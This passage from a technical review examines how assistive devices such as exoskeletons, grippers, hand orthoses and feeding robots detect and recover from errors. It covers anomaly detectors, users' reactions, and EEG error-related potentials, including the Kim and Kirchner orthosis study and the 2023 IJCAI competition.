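For a leg exoskeleton, removing power can cause the fall that the stop was meant to prevent. Suppose that a person who weighs 70 kilograms has just put all their weight on one leg. The knee is slightly bent, and the line of their body weight passes 5 centimetres behind the joint. Their weight, about 690 newtons, tends to bend the knee further with a torque of

690 × 0.05 ≈ 35 newton-metres.

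Someone with working thigh muscles can resist this torque without the exoskeleton. If the wearer's legs are paralysed, the motor has to supply whatever the crutches do not. When the power goes off, the knee begins to bend, which moves the joint further from the line of the body's weight. The torque increases with that distance, doubling to about 70 newton-metres at 10 centimetres, so the leg gives way faster and faster.

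The safest way for an exoskeleton to stop depends on the phase of the step. Locking the knee would support a standing leg, but in mid-swing it could make the toe catch on the floor or the foot land in the wrong place. An exoskeleton that still has power can support the standing leg, finish the swing and stop with both feet on the ground. If the battery or motor has failed, it needs a mechanical lock or damper that works without electricity.

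Stopping upright doesn't end the danger either. In the ABLE trial, the participant whose exoskeleton lost its connection was hurt while sitting down. A safe stop for a leg exoskeleton has to include a way of getting the wearer into a chair.

### Finishing a failed grasp with the wrist

Some devices let the user complete a movement that the motor has failed to finish. Chang and colleagues tested this with their wearable gripper, which the user's wrist and a motor can both close. An angle in its linkage, β, is 95 degrees when the gripper is open and about 65 when it holds the test object:

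β = 95 − (wrist movement + motor movement).

A grasp therefore takes about 30 degrees of movement, which can come from the wrist and the motor in any proportion. The user holds a handle and feels through it how firmly the gripper has closed.

Nine people from the University of California, Berkeley, with an average age of 22 to 23, wore the gripper on their left arms and moved foam blocks between small platforms. They controlled it by saying "open" and "close". They believed that software was recognising their voices, but a researcher was pressing buttons. The researchers introduced some errors deliberately, and using buttons ruled out accidental speech-recognition errors.

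Each participant completed nine rounds of nine grasps. The gripper worked normally in the first three rounds and the last three. In each of the middle three rounds, the motor stopped too early on four of the nine grasps, after moving 6 to 18 degrees. To hold the block, the user had to supply the missing 12 to 24 degrees by bending the hand back at the wrist.

Participants recovered from most of these errors and dropped, on average, one block or fewer per round. When the motor began to fail, they applied more force to the handle, but the number of drops, the time per round and the effort they reported did not rise detectably.

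The errors also changed when people used their wrists. In the normal rounds, they kept the wrist still and let the motor grasp the block. Even in the rounds with errors, nobody helped while the motor was moving, although they could have and were under time pressure. They waited for it to stop and then finished the grasp if necessary. An indicator light may have encouraged this, because it came on each time the motor finished. It came on even after failed grasps, so users couldn't tell from the light whether the block was secure.

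Trust changed more than performance. Participants' average trust score for the gripper was 69% after they watched a demonstration and rose to 86% once they had used it. Their scores fell significantly in the rounds with errors, even though they corrected most of the errors themselves, and returned to the earlier level when the motor worked again.

One change in behaviour persisted into the last three rounds, when participants still increased their force on the handle more sharply at the start of each transfer than they had before the errors. This could be lingering caution, or it could be practice, since by then they were also working faster and reporting less effort. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because every participant had the errors in the middle of the session and there was no error-free comparison group.

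Some participants spoke louder or leaned towards the microphone after an error because they thought the gripper had misheard them. People may blame themselves for a device's failure and then correct the wrong thing.

The results apply to an error that was easy to repair. The researchers had warned participants that the prototype might malfunction and had shown them how to finish a grasp. The motor stopped before completing the grasp but never opened the gripper, and the blocks were foam. If the gripper opened while holding a cup of coffee, the user would have to close a widening gap with the wrist before the cup fell. That would also require a strong enough wrist, and people with weak hands often have weak wrists too.

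### Countermanding with an opposing muscle signal

A user needs to be able to reverse a device that is moving the wrong way. *Robot Learning with Sparsity and Scarcity* (Xu, 2025) describes a hand orthosis for people who have had a stroke that lets the user reverse a movement while it is happening. An armband with eight electrodes records electrical activity in the forearm muscles (EMG), and a decoder classifies it as "open", "close" or "relax". A motor straightens the fingers for "open" and releases them for "close", so that the user can close the hand with their own strength. If the orthosis starts to open at the wrong moment, the user tries to close the hand, and the motor releases the fingers.

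The orthosis treats "relax" as a command to stay in its previous state, so users don't have to keep their muscles tensed to keep the hand open. But this also means they can't stop the device by relaxing, which is the first thing many people would think to do. A device that moved only while the user kept up a command would stop more naturally but would tire them sooner.

The user can countermand the device fairly quickly. In *Reciprocal Learning of Intent Inferral with Augmented Visual Feedback for Stroke*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested a version whose software recorded 50 EMG samples a second and took the median of the last 20 predictions, which covers 0.4 seconds. A new signal has to fill about half of that window to outweigh the old one, so the software adds a delay of roughly 0.2 seconds.

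Accuracy is a bigger problem. When Xu and colleagues first trained the decoder for five stroke survivors, it was right between 61% and 86% of the time, depending on the person. A stroke can make muscles that should work separately contract together, and trying harder makes this worse. A user who strains to reverse a wrong movement may therefore produce a signal that is harder to read. The correction also passes through the same decoder that made the error, so whatever caused the first misreading, such as a slipped armband, may cause another.

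A separate signal would avoid this. *User-Driven Functional Movement Training with a Wearable Hand Robot after Stroke* (2019) found that EMG control worked for only some patients and offered the others a harness on the opposite shoulder. Lowering the shoulder opened the hand and shrugging let it close. Because the harness used the unaffected side of the body, it worked across different patterns of impairment. The movement was less intuitive, however, and had limited value as therapy. Those drawbacks matter less if the harness is used only for an occasional stop, so an orthosis could use EMG for ordinary control and the shoulder harness for cancelling errors.

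### Monitoring a feeding robot

An assistive robot can monitor its user as well as its own joints. Park, Hoshi and Kemp (2017), in *A Multimodal Anomaly Detector for Robot-Assisted Feeding Using an LSTM-based Variational Autoencoder*, combined 17 signals from a feeding robot, including the position of the user's mouth, sounds, the force on the spoon and the torque in the arm. Their detector flags anomalies, or departures from the pattern of past successful feedings, so it can detect problems that nobody specified in advance.

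The detector is a neural network that compresses the 17 signals at each moment into three numbers and then reconstructs the signals from them. For each signal it produces an expected value μ and a typical spread σ. Having learned only from normal feedings, it reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly. If the measured value is *x*, that signal adds

(*x* − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²)

to an anomaly score. Suppose that the network expects a force of 1 newton on the spoon and the sensor measures 3. If the force normally varies little at that point, with σ = 0.5, the signal adds 8.2 to the score. If it normally varies a lot, with σ = 2, the signal adds only 2.1.

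Some stages of a feeding produce high scores even when nothing is wrong. The detector therefore estimates the normal score for the current stage and raises an alarm only when the actual score exceeds it by a margin *c*. If the normal score were 2 while the spoon moved through the air and 6 as it entered the mouth, a margin of 3 would set the thresholds at 5 and 9. A smaller margin catches more anomalies but causes more false alarms.

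Park and colleagues tested the detector on 1,555 feedings of 24 people without disabilities. The feedings included 12 kinds of anomaly. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which summarises how well a detector separates normal from anomalous feedings over all possible margins. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector reached 0.871, which was 0.044 higher than their previous method. Using all 17 signals instead of four summary measures chosen by engineers raised the AUC by 0.064.

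This is useful but far from good enough to replace a person. In *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding*, the same laboratory tested its feeding robot with eight people with motor impairments. It made the monitor less sensitive to avoid false alarms, because the study was not about anomaly detection and an experimenter stood by with a stop button. The study's high success rate is therefore weak evidence that the monitor works well. In an earlier trial, one of the researchers ate from the robot on 22 days, and 16 of 444 attempts failed, some because of false alarms.

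The user can also still be in danger after a monitor has correctly stopped the robot. Evans has difficulty chewing and swallowing, so the team gave him yogurt and sat him upright to reduce the risk of food entering his airway. If he choked, withdrawing the spoon would not help him, and he could not call out. The researchers suggest that robots for such users may need an alarm that alerts a caregiver.

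A robot can make the same error at every meal, such as always bringing the next bite too soon. This kind of error isn't an anomaly, and stopping the robot each time would be tedious. FEAST, a newer feeding system described in *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, lets users say or type what they would prefer, and a language model changes the robot's sequence of actions accordingly. Two people tried it at home over five days.

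### Detecting errors from faces, speech and gestures

People often react visibly when a robot makes an error, and software could use those reactions to detect errors that the robot's own sensors miss. Stiber and colleagues installed a coffee robot in a university hallway, and 42 of its 43 errors drew a visible or audible reaction. People talked, smiled, leaned in or reached over to help. Two human coders found these reactions in recordings and also marked the errors, so the result is an upper limit on the share of errors that software could detect from reactions in that setting. It does not account for false alarms.

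Many of the reactions were just as common when nothing had gone wrong:

| Reaction | Share of 43 errors | Share of 39 interactions, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

A smile is almost useless as a sign of error here. A grimace is much better evidence, but most errors did not produce one. Some people also reacted when the robot did what it was meant to do, such as gripping a cup tightly, or when it got a step right after failing at it earlier.

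The average reaction came 18.8 seconds after a person could first have noticed the error. The standard deviation was almost twice as large, so a few very late reactions probably raised the average. This delay may be acceptable when a robot fails to put a cup under a coffee machine, but an arm orthosis would usually have finished its movement long before then.

Detecting errors automatically is harder than these recordings might suggest. Cao and colleagues trained a simple model on facial movements, head position and speech, and tested it as if the conversations were happening live. It caught 39.5% of departures from the robot's design, with 163 false alarms in 20 sessions. It caught 29% of errors from the user's perspective, with 97 false alarms. If the test sessions were of average length, that is roughly 50 and 30 false alarms an hour. On this second task, the model still classified 97%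 of short stretches of conversation correctly, because only about 3% of them contained an error. Two teams later beat these baseline results.

Pioldi, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *REPAIR-Bench*, did better using only the face and head. Their data came from people who asked a robotic hospital cart for supplies and received either a helpful answer or one of four kinds of failure. The model divided each recording into stretches before and after the failure and reached an F1 score of 0.80 out of 1. F1 combines the share of relevant stretches found with the share of flagged stretches that were correct. The model's estimate of when the failure occurred was typically off by about 3 seconds. Taking account of how the same person had reacted in earlier trials also helped.

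Four out of five trials in the experiment included a failure, so the model had few chances to raise false alarms. In daily use, a feeding robot may work correctly for days. Identifying which failure had occurred was also much harder than detecting one, with an F1 score of only 0.44. An assistive robot would often need that information, because a spoon that is too hot requires a different response from one that arrives too early.

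#### Users with limited speech or facial movement

None of these three studies shows that the method works for people who cannot speak or whose faces move little, and it would probably work less well for them. Parkinson's disease can make a face less expressive, and a stroke can paralyse one side of it, so a robot that treats a still face as a sign of satisfaction would miss errors. A person with involuntary movements may grimace when nothing is wrong, so a model trained on other people's faces would raise false alarms.

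People also reveal less when they are alone. In the coffee robot study, groups said something informative about 96% of the errors, but people on their own did so for only 15%. Someone who eats alone with a robot may therefore say nothing about an error, even if they can speak. Their face is also harder to read during a meal, because the jaw is already moving and the robot's hand or spoon may hide part of the face. The feeding robot's designers had to raise its camera so that less of the face was hidden.

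Training a model on the user's own reactions might help, particularly if the user has a reliable signal such as an upward glance or a sound. But a deliberate signal is a stop command, and a switch may detect it more reliably than a camera. EEG detection is attractive for these users because it requires neither speech nor visible movement.

### Messages from the device to the user

A device can also help its user catch errors by showing what it is about to do. The hand orthosis of Xu, Chen and colleagues has two bars of lights on the back of the hand, whose heights show the probabilities the decoder assigns to "open" (green) and "close" (red). If both are at medium height, the wearer can see that the signal is ambiguous and try a different muscle contraction.

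After the five stroke survivors practised with these lights, the researchers collected new data and retrained the decoder. Accuracy rose from 61% to 88% for one person and from 86% to 94% for another. For the other three, it changed by no more than two percentage points. Practising with the lights may have helped the two who improved to produce clearer signals. However, the second test may have been easier, because it did not repeat the four conditions of the first, which had the arm on or off the table and the motor on or off. There was also no comparison group that practised without the lights.

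A displayed probability is useful as a warning only if it is accurate. When the orthosis shows 80% for "open", the user should actually be trying to open the hand about eight times out of ten. A decoder that shows 99% but is often wrong would encourage users to relax when they should be watching for errors.

A warning vibration at the moment an exoskeleton starts to move comes too late for the wearer to brace. People need about a fifth of a second to react to a simple touch or sound, and longer to decide what it means and move. Warning the wearer half a second earlier would help, but the exoskeleton would have to delay every movement by half a second.

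Spoken or written explanations take longer still. In *Embodied Hazard Mitigation using Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025), a patrolling robot took between 2.5 and 25.2 seconds to turn a camera image into an explanation or alert, and 84% of its responses came within 14 seconds. The robot was not an assistive device, and newer models may be faster. Even 2.5 seconds is too long to warn someone about a step that is already under way. Explanations are more useful after the device has stopped, when the user is deciding whether it is safe to continue.

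The best form of message also depends on the user's body and attention. A vibrating cuff on the shin is no use to someone without feeling in the legs, so an exoskeleton for that person should vibrate against the shoulder or hand. Lights work only if the user is looking at the device, and people can stop paying attention when a robot keeps failing. After repeated errors by the coffee robot, participants disengaged in almost half of the interactions, for example by turning to their phones. Speech reaches someone who is looking elsewhere, but it can interrupt a dinner conversation, and everyone at the table can hear about the error.

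Too many false warnings lead to alarm fatigue, in which people ignore or switch off an alarm because it is usually wrong. Suppose a prosthesis makes 1,080 movements a day, of which 1% are errors, and a detector catches 80% of the errors and falsely flags 10% of the correct movements. The detector would give about 9 justified warnings a day and 107 false ones. If it falsely flagged only 1% of correct movements, it would still give about 11 false warnings a day, slightly more than the justified ones.

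There is little direct evidence on alarm fatigue among users of assistive robots, but the feeding-robot team's decision to make its monitor less sensitive shows that false alarms quickly become a nuisance, even in a supervised study. A device can reduce this burden by matching its response to the danger. It might signal a doubtful grasp with a light, vibrate when the user is holding something hot, and stop only when an injury is likely.

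A warning should also make clear what the user can safely do about the error. Some people tried to help the coffee robot by moving items into place, but it could not recognise their help and carried on with its programme. Some of these attempts caused new errors, which the participants blamed on the robot. For someone wearing a gripper, the message "Grip incomplete: extend your wrist" would be more useful than a red light alone, which might lead them to repeat the command more loudly.

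## How the brain's response to an error can be detected

People often notice that a device is moving the wrong way before they can say so or reach a button. Noticing the error produces an error-related potential (ErrP) in their EEG without any effort. An assistive robot that could detect the ErrP would have evidence of its user's intent that does not come from the decoder that made the error.

### The error-related potential

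An ErrP is a series of small rises and falls in voltage during roughly the first second after an error. To see it, researchers average the EEG over many errors and subtract the average over many correct actions. Chavarriaga, Sobolewski and Millán (2014), in *Errare machinale est*, describe the usual result when a person steers a cursor with brain signals and it moves the wrong way. The difference reaches a positive peak about 0.2 seconds after the movement, a larger negative peak at 0.25 seconds and then a large positive peak at 0.32 seconds. The peaks appear over the front and centre of the scalp, around the midline electrode position FCz. They probably originate in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes.

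Averaging is necessary because the brain's other activity is larger than the ErrP. Suppose the response peaks at 5 microvolts and the background typically varies by 20. Averaging over 60 errors reduces the background to 20/√60, or about 2.6 microvolts, and the peak becomes visible. An orthosis has to respond to a single error, so its software must recognise the pattern in one second of noisy signal.

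Kim and Kirchner (2023), in *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction*, list four types of ErrP, which differ in how the person encounters the error:

| Type | What the person recognises | Example with an assistive robot |
|---|---|---|
| Response | Their own slip | A wheelchair driver puffs on the tube when they meant to sip. |
| Feedback | A signal that something went wrong | A light shows that a gripper has missed the cup. |
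| Observation | Someone else's error, or a machine's, while watching | A diner watches a feeding robot miss a piece of food. |
| Interaction | A machine's wrong response to their own command | An orthosis straightens an arm that its wearer wanted to bend. |

When a person makes an error, a negative wave appears within 50 to 100 milliseconds. A positive wave follows further back on the head, and its size is linked to whether the person is aware of the error. When the person learns of an error through feedback, the negative wave comes later, 200 to 300 milliseconds after the feedback. A common explanation for all four types of error response is that the brain registers a difference between the expected and actual outcomes.

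The size of the response also depends on the person's state. Chavarriaga and colleagues report smaller ErrPs in people who only monitor a device than in people who control it. *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* (Achanccaray, Clodic and Roy, 2026) describes experiments in which mental arithmetic and boredom also weakened the response. A wearer who is talking to a friend may therefore produce a weaker signal than a laboratory participant waiting for the next error.

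### From psychology to robot control

Psychologists first described the error-related potential (ErrP) in the early 1990s, in tasks where people had to respond quickly and sometimes chose wrongly. In 2000, Schalk and colleagues found a similar response in four people when their brain-controlled cursor went to the wrong place. Ferrez and Millán then used software that moved the cursor back whenever it detected an ErrP after a movement. In two people, this reduced the error rate from about 30% to less than 9%, according to Chavarriaga and colleagues.

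Robots can also learn from the signal. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and becomes less likely to repeat those that bring a penalty, and a detected ErrP can serve as the penalty. *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control* (2025) trained software to recognise ErrPs in the EEG of 12 people who had watched a robot make errors, then used those stored recordings to simulate a human's reactions while training a robot's controller in this way.

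Achanccaray and colleagues found 13 studies that used ErrPs in human-robot collaboration. All took place in laboratories, and average detection accuracy ranged from 54% to 87.2%. Participants recognised the errors by sight. Earlier experiments with vibrating wristbands also relied on sight, because the error was a wrong movement on a screen. Someone wearing an orthosis may feel an error while looking elsewhere, and Kim and Kirchner wanted to know whether an error that is felt but not seen also produces a detectable ErrP.

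### An orthosis that reversed direction

In their experiment, eight healthy, right-handed students (four men and four women, average age 21.8) wore the push-controlled elbow orthosis of Kueper and colleagues on the right arm. After each push, the motor bent or straightened the arm through 80 degrees. In six of the 30 movements in each run, the orthosis reversed for a quarter of a second and then continued in the original direction. The students squeezed an air-filled ball in the left hand whenever they felt a reversal.

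The timing of the errors was partly predictable. Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2024) explain in *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors* that the orthosis never reversed in the first two movements of a run or in two consecutive movements. When it did reverse, it always did so after about 32 of the 80 degrees. During correct movements, the software marked the EEG at about the same position, so the later analysis compared the same point in both kinds of movement.

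Each student had one session without errors and another to learn how the errors felt, then completed ten runs. Kim and Kirchner count 32 movements per run because they include two extra movements at the end, which never had errors. By their count, each student made 260 correct movements and experienced 60 errors.

The students stood still and looked at a black cross on a white wall, which reduced electrical noise from eye and body movements. This also made it hard to watch the arm, but they could still see and hear during the experiment, as Kueper and colleagues note in the first version of the dataset paper. A motor may sound different when it reverses, so the students may have heard the errors as well as felt them.

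The students squeezed the ball after 471 of the 480 errors, or 98.1%. (Kim and Kirchner's text gives 98.82%, but its miss rate of 1.88% agrees with 98.1%.) They also squeezed it five times when there was no error. The median response time was 0.72 seconds, so the reversal had usually ended almost half a second before the squeeze. The students' individual medians ranged from 0.61 to 0.91 seconds.

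### From 64 electrodes to one decision

Kim and Kirchner's software classified each movement as correct or wrong using the EEG from 0.1 seconds before the reversal to 1 second after it. For correct movements, it used the same period around the matching point. The EEG was recorded from 64 electrodes, with 500 measurements a second.

They then shifted each channel so that its average was zero, kept only frequencies between 0.1 and 12 cycles per second, and reduced the data to 50 measurements a second. An ErrP rises and falls over tenths of a second, so these steps remove little of it. The filter removes much of the noise from muscles and mains electricity, which varies faster. The later steps used 50 measurements from each of the 64 channels, or 3,200 numbers per movement.

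#### Combining the electrodes

A method called xDAWN reduced the 64 channels to seven. Each new channel is a weighted sum of the originals,

*y*(*t*) = *w*₁*x*₁(*t*) + *w*₂*x*₂(*t*) + … + *w*₆₄*x*₆₄(*t*),

where *x*₁(*t*) is the voltage at the first electrode at time *t*. The method chooses weights that make the response to errors as large as possible compared with everything else. Suppose that one electrode records 5 microvolts of ErrP plus some background, and its neighbour records 1 microvolt of ErrP plus the same background. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 4 microvolts of ErrP and no background. Real electrodes never share their background so neatly, which is why the software needs many of them and has to learn the weights from examples. After this step, a movement amounted to 7 × 50 = 350 numbers.

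#### Comparing the pattern with a typical error

The next step summarised the movement as a covariance matrix, a type of table that Mitra and colleagues also used for their exoskeleton. On its own, this table doesn't depend on the order of the measurements. Shuffling the 50 time points in the same way for every channel would destroy the sequence of peaks that makes up an ErrP but leave the table unchanged.

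Kim and Kirchner avoided this by using a technique from Barachant and Congedo, which adds seven channels containing the average response to an error to the seven channels from the new movement. The table then has 14 rows and 14 columns, and also shows how closely the new signal rises and falls in time with a typical error response.

With only 50 time points, some entries will be unreliable, so the software adjusted the table slightly towards a simpler one in which all channels vary equally and independently. This adjustment, called shrinkage, also ensures the table has the mathematical properties needed for the next step.

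#### Turning the table into a list

Covariance matrices don't behave like ordinary lists of numbers. With a single channel, the matrix is one number, the variance, and ratios between variances are more informative than differences. For example, the variances 1, 4 and 16 increase by a factor of four each time, but the differences between them are 3 and 12. Dividing each variance by the middle value and taking the natural logarithm gives −1.39, 0 and 1.39, which are equally spaced.

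The software did the same for whole matrices. It found a central matrix *G*, a form of geometric mean, and converted each movement's matrix *C* into

*S* = log(*G*^(−1/2) *C* *G*^(−1/2)).

Here log is the matrix logarithm, and multiplying by *G*^(−1/2) on both sides corresponds to dividing by the middle value. The result is a point in the tangent space, a flat approximation to the curved space of covariance matrices, where ordinary linear methods work better.

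*S* also has 14 rows and 14 columns, but the entries above its diagonal repeat those below. That leaves 14 × 15 / 2 = 105 different numbers. The software multiplied the off-diagonal ones by √2, because each stands for two entries, and put all the numbers on a common scale.

#### Drawing the boundary

Finally, a linear support vector machine (SVM) classified the list of 105 numbers. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant, and reports an error if the total is above zero. Training an SVM favors a boundary with a wide gap between correct and wrong movements, while tolerating some examples on the wrong side. A separate search within the training data determined how much to tolerate. Because correct movements were much more common, the software counted each error twice as heavily during training. Otherwise the SVM could have done well by calling most movements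 correct.

### How accurate the classifier was

Kim and Kirchner trained and tested a separate classifier for each student. They divided the student's movements into ten parts, trained the classifier on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Balanced accuracy averaged 0.975 and ranged from 0.934 to 0.998. On average, the classifiers detected 95.9% of errors and left 99.2% of correct movements unflagged. For a typical student, that is about two missed errors out of 59 and two false alarms in 260 correct movements.

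The test was easy in one respect, since the training and test movements came from the same person on the same day. It also left out every movement with a wrong or missing response, including nine errors after which nobody squeezed the ball. This makes sense for studying how the brain responds to errors that people recognise, but an error the user doesn't notice may still spill a drink. Counting all nine as misses would lower the detection rate from 0.959 to 0.959 × 471/480, or about 0.941, so excluding them had only a small effect.

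A separate analysis of the same recordings, *Advancing passive BCIs* (Pan, Zander and Klug, 2024), got lower scores. It used eight of the ten runs and kept all 48 errors per student. It averaged the voltage over short intervals, calculated how those averages changed and selected the 150 most informative values for an SVM. The average balanced accuracy was 89.9%, with a detection rate of 83.1%. A simpler version with 1,024 plain averages reached 91.3%.

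Kim and Kirchner's more elaborate method probably explains part of the difference, and they also had more training data. The way they tested the method may be another reason. The software uses information about which movements were errors to calculate the xDAWN weights, so it should leave out the test movements. Kim and Kirchner don't say whether they recalculated the weights for each of the ten tests. If they calculated them once from all the data, their scores would be somewhat too high. Pan and colleagues separated the test data before selecting their features.

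Even so, both analyses found a strong signal. Pan and colleagues still exceeded 87% with most types of feature after reducing their list to ten values. It is less clear whether the signal came from the recognition of an error, the hand response that followed, or the jolt of a motor reversing against the arm.

### Recognition or hand response

The researchers excluded errors without a squeeze from the main analysis, and no correct movement came with a squeeze. A classifier that detected only squeezes could therefore have scored 100%. The squeeze usually fell inside the one-second window, and the brain begins to prepare a hand movement before the hand moves.

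Kim and Kirchner ran additional tests with two of the students. One repeated the whole experiment on another day without responding to the errors. The other completed a few runs without responding and a few in which he deliberately delayed the response, on average until 4.54 seconds after the error. For this student, the researchers used the classifier they had trained on the ordinary runs:

| Student | Training runs | Test runs | Detection rate | Correct-rejection rate | Balanced accuracy |
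|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal response | Normal response | 0.986 | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| 1 | No response | No response | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.991 |
| 8 | Normal response | Normal response | 0.889 | 0.982 | 0.934 |
| 8 | Normal response | No response | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.913 |
| 8 | Normal response | Delayed response | 0.533 | 0.962 | 0.747 |

The best evidence that errors can be detected without a squeeze is the result for student 1 without a response. That classifier was trained on data with no squeezes and still detected nearly all the errors. The classifiers in the main experiment may still have used the squeeze, because a classifier can rely on one signal when it is present and another when it isn't.

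The transfer tests with student 8 address this more directly, but they involved very few errors. The published rates for the test without a response are consistent with 12 errors, all detected, and 9 false alarms in 52 correct movements. Those counts would come from two runs, but Kim and Kirchner report recording three. With only 12 errors, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. The rates for the delayed response are consistent with 8 detections in 15 errors and 3 false alarms in 78 correct movements.

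The classifier caught every error when the student did not respond and about half when he responded late. Neither test had a squeeze within the window, so a classifier that depended heavily on the squeeze should have missed errors in both. To respond late, the student had to hold back a squeeze for several seconds, which is a task in itself and may have changed the EEG. Kim and Kirchner suspect that features related to hand movement misled the classifier in the late-response test, so they don't rule out that it had learned some of these features.

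In the test without a response, the rate of false alarms, where a correct movement is taken for an error, rose from 1.8% to 17.3%. The missing squeeze can't directly explain this rise, because the student hadn't squeezed the ball after correct movements in the training runs either. The EEG may have drifted between runs, or the student may have been paying attention differently when he had nothing to do.

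Other evidence counts against the squeeze as the main signal. Pan and colleagues found that the most informative activity was a positive wave over the centre and back of the head, which peaked about 0.4 seconds after the error, well before the typical squeeze. In a later live competition with one of the students, their classifier detected six of ten errors with a squeeze and six of ten without one.

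A stricter check is possible because Kueper and colleagues also recorded EMG from both arms, including a muscle that bends the fingers, and made the data public. Researchers could use the EMG to find when the left hand began to tense, then train a classifier only on the EEG before that moment. If the classifier still worked, the hand movement itself could not be responsible, though the EEG might still reflect some preparation for it.

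Newer experiments still have this problem. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched a computer-controlled figure move through a maze and pressed a button when it ignored an arrow. The researchers measured the EEG around the button press for errors, but around the figure's arrival at a junction for correct movements, so the two kinds of recording differed in timing as well as in hand movement. Decoding accuracy was 91.2% when sounds and vibrations agreed with what participants saw, and 81.7% with sight alone. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that hand movement may have contributed. The orthosis experiment is better designed in this respect because it measured erroneous and correct movements from the same arm position.

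### Recognition or jolt

None of the tests with student 1 or student 8 could separate the brain's response to recognising an error from its response to the jolt, because the motor reversed in every error. A sudden reversal stretches muscles, presses on the skin and makes a noise. A force that unexpectedly pushes a reaching hand off course can itself produce a negative wave over the front and centre of the scalp, and the wave is larger when the hand is pushed further.

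Rare events that a person is watching for also produce a large positive wave, the P300, about 0.3 seconds or more after they occur. One form of it, the P3b, is strongest towards the back of the head. It doesn't require an error. Someone who has to press a button at every high-pitched beep in a series of low ones will produce it. In the orthosis experiment, errors were rare and the students' only task was to report them, so conditions were good for a P300.

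Kueper and colleagues examined one student's average EEG and found a P3b. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that they could not observe an ErrP in this student, perhaps because the error was so simple or because the P3b hid it. In the published version, they wrote more cautiously that they could not observe a strongly expressed ErrP. Averaged over all eight students, the EEG had the expected sequence, with a negative peak at about 0.25 seconds, a positive wave between 0.3 and 0.5 seconds and another negative peak at about 0.6 seconds. But the positive wave was stronger than in most ErrP studies, and only some students showed the classic pattern clearly.

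Rarity probably doesn't explain ErrPs in general. Chavarriaga and colleagues describe experiments in which 40% or 50% of a cursor's movements were wrong, and similar but smaller ErrPs still appeared. However, those errors were ordinary cursor movements in the wrong direction, with no jolt to distinguish them from correct movements.

The consequences of the error may also matter. In Maurer, Maurer and Müller (2015), *Neural correlates of error prediction in a complex motor task*, people threw a virtual ball, and on throws that missed the target, a sharp negative wave peaked 0.25 seconds after they released it. A missed throw is a failure, but the orthosis resumed its movement after a quarter of a second and took the arm where the student wanted it to go. The students may have registered the reversal more as an odd event than as a failure.

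A better experiment would include jolts that are not errors and errors without a jolt. Researchers could agree with the wearer that a brief reversal means "halfway there", so that it feels like an error but is expected and harmless. A classifier that still flagged the reversal would be responding to the jolt. They could also make the orthosis respond to the wearer's push by moving smoothly in the wrong direction from the start. The errors that the students missed might also have helped if there had been more than nine, because a classifier that flagged errors nobody noticed could hardly have been detecting the recognition of an error.

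The distinction matters in practice because an orthosis's own sensors can detect a jolt long before a one-second window of EEG is complete. Brain signals would be most useful when the motor has followed its command and only the wearer knows that the command was wrong.

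## Whether brain-based error detection works in live use

Kim and Kirchner cut their EEG recordings into one-second segments that each began just before a possible reversal, so their classifier only had to classify each segment as following an error or not. In daily use, nothing marks when an orthosis might make an error, so its software has to monitor the EEG continuously and repeatedly check whether one has just occurred.

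Detecting errors in live use is harder because nothing marks when the brain's response should begin, and because every check can produce a false alarm. Software that checks the signal every 40 milliseconds makes 1,500 checks a minute. If 0.8% of them produced false alarms, there would be 12 a minute. Neighbouring checks share most of their data, so the false alarms would tend to come in bursts, but even one burst a minute would make an orthosis very tiresome to wear.

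Batzianoulis, Iwane and colleagues (2021), in *Customizing skills for assistive robotic manipulators*, tested decoders with 13 people who watched a robot arm move past obstacles. During live use, the average decoder was right 83% of the time on marked windows and 70% on the continuous signal. On the earlier calibration recordings, the figures were 84% and 71%. Accuracy therefore fell by 13 points when the markers were removed, but by only one point between calibration and live use.

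### The 2023 competition

The researchers behind the orthosis experiment invited other teams to detect the orthosis's errors in a competition at the 2023 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI). *IntEr-HRI Competition*, by Chari, Kueper and colleagues, describes an offline stage with stored recordings and an online stage with live EEG.

In the offline stage, teams trained their software on eight of each student's ten runs, in which the errors were marked. They then had to find the errors in the other two, unmarked runs by naming exactly six moments per run. Each prediction received one penalty point for every millisecond it came after the true error, or 1,000 points if it came too early or more than a second late. Six teams registered, and the three that solved the task went on to the online stage.

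Pan and colleagues, the eventual winners, found 58 of the 96 errors in these unmarked runs. They also relied on rules of the experiment that errors in daily life don't follow. They knew that each run had six errors and that errors never occurred in two consecutive movements, so their software ignored the seven seconds after each detection.

The online stage took place in August 2023, more than three months after the original recordings. One of the eight students wore the orthosis again in Bremen while the teams received the EEG over the internet. The teams knew in advance which student it would be, but they could not recalibrate their software. The student completed four runs, each with 30 movements and five errors. The student squeezed the ball after errors in two of the runs and did not respond to them in the other two.

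Two of the three finalists did not detect a single error. One of them was the team that had won the offline stage. Pan and colleagues had these results:

| Run | Errors detected | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze, run 1 | 2 of 5 | 1 | 68.3% |
| Squeeze, run 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 | 88.3% |
| No response, run 1 | 2 of 5 | 0 | 70.0% |
| No response, run 2 | 4 of 5 | 0 | 90.0% |

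The classifier of Pan and colleagues detected 12 of this student's 20 errors and raised two false alarms in 120 movements, which gives a balanced accuracy of 79%. On marked recordings, it had reached 95.7% for the same student, and the three finalists had averaged about 90%. The size of the drop is uncertain because, with only 20 errors, the true detection rate for this student could plausibly lie anywhere from 36% to 81%. The organisers also ignored predictions made between movements, so the test didn't measure how often the software would raise a false alarm while the wearer was resting.

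#### How the winning software worked

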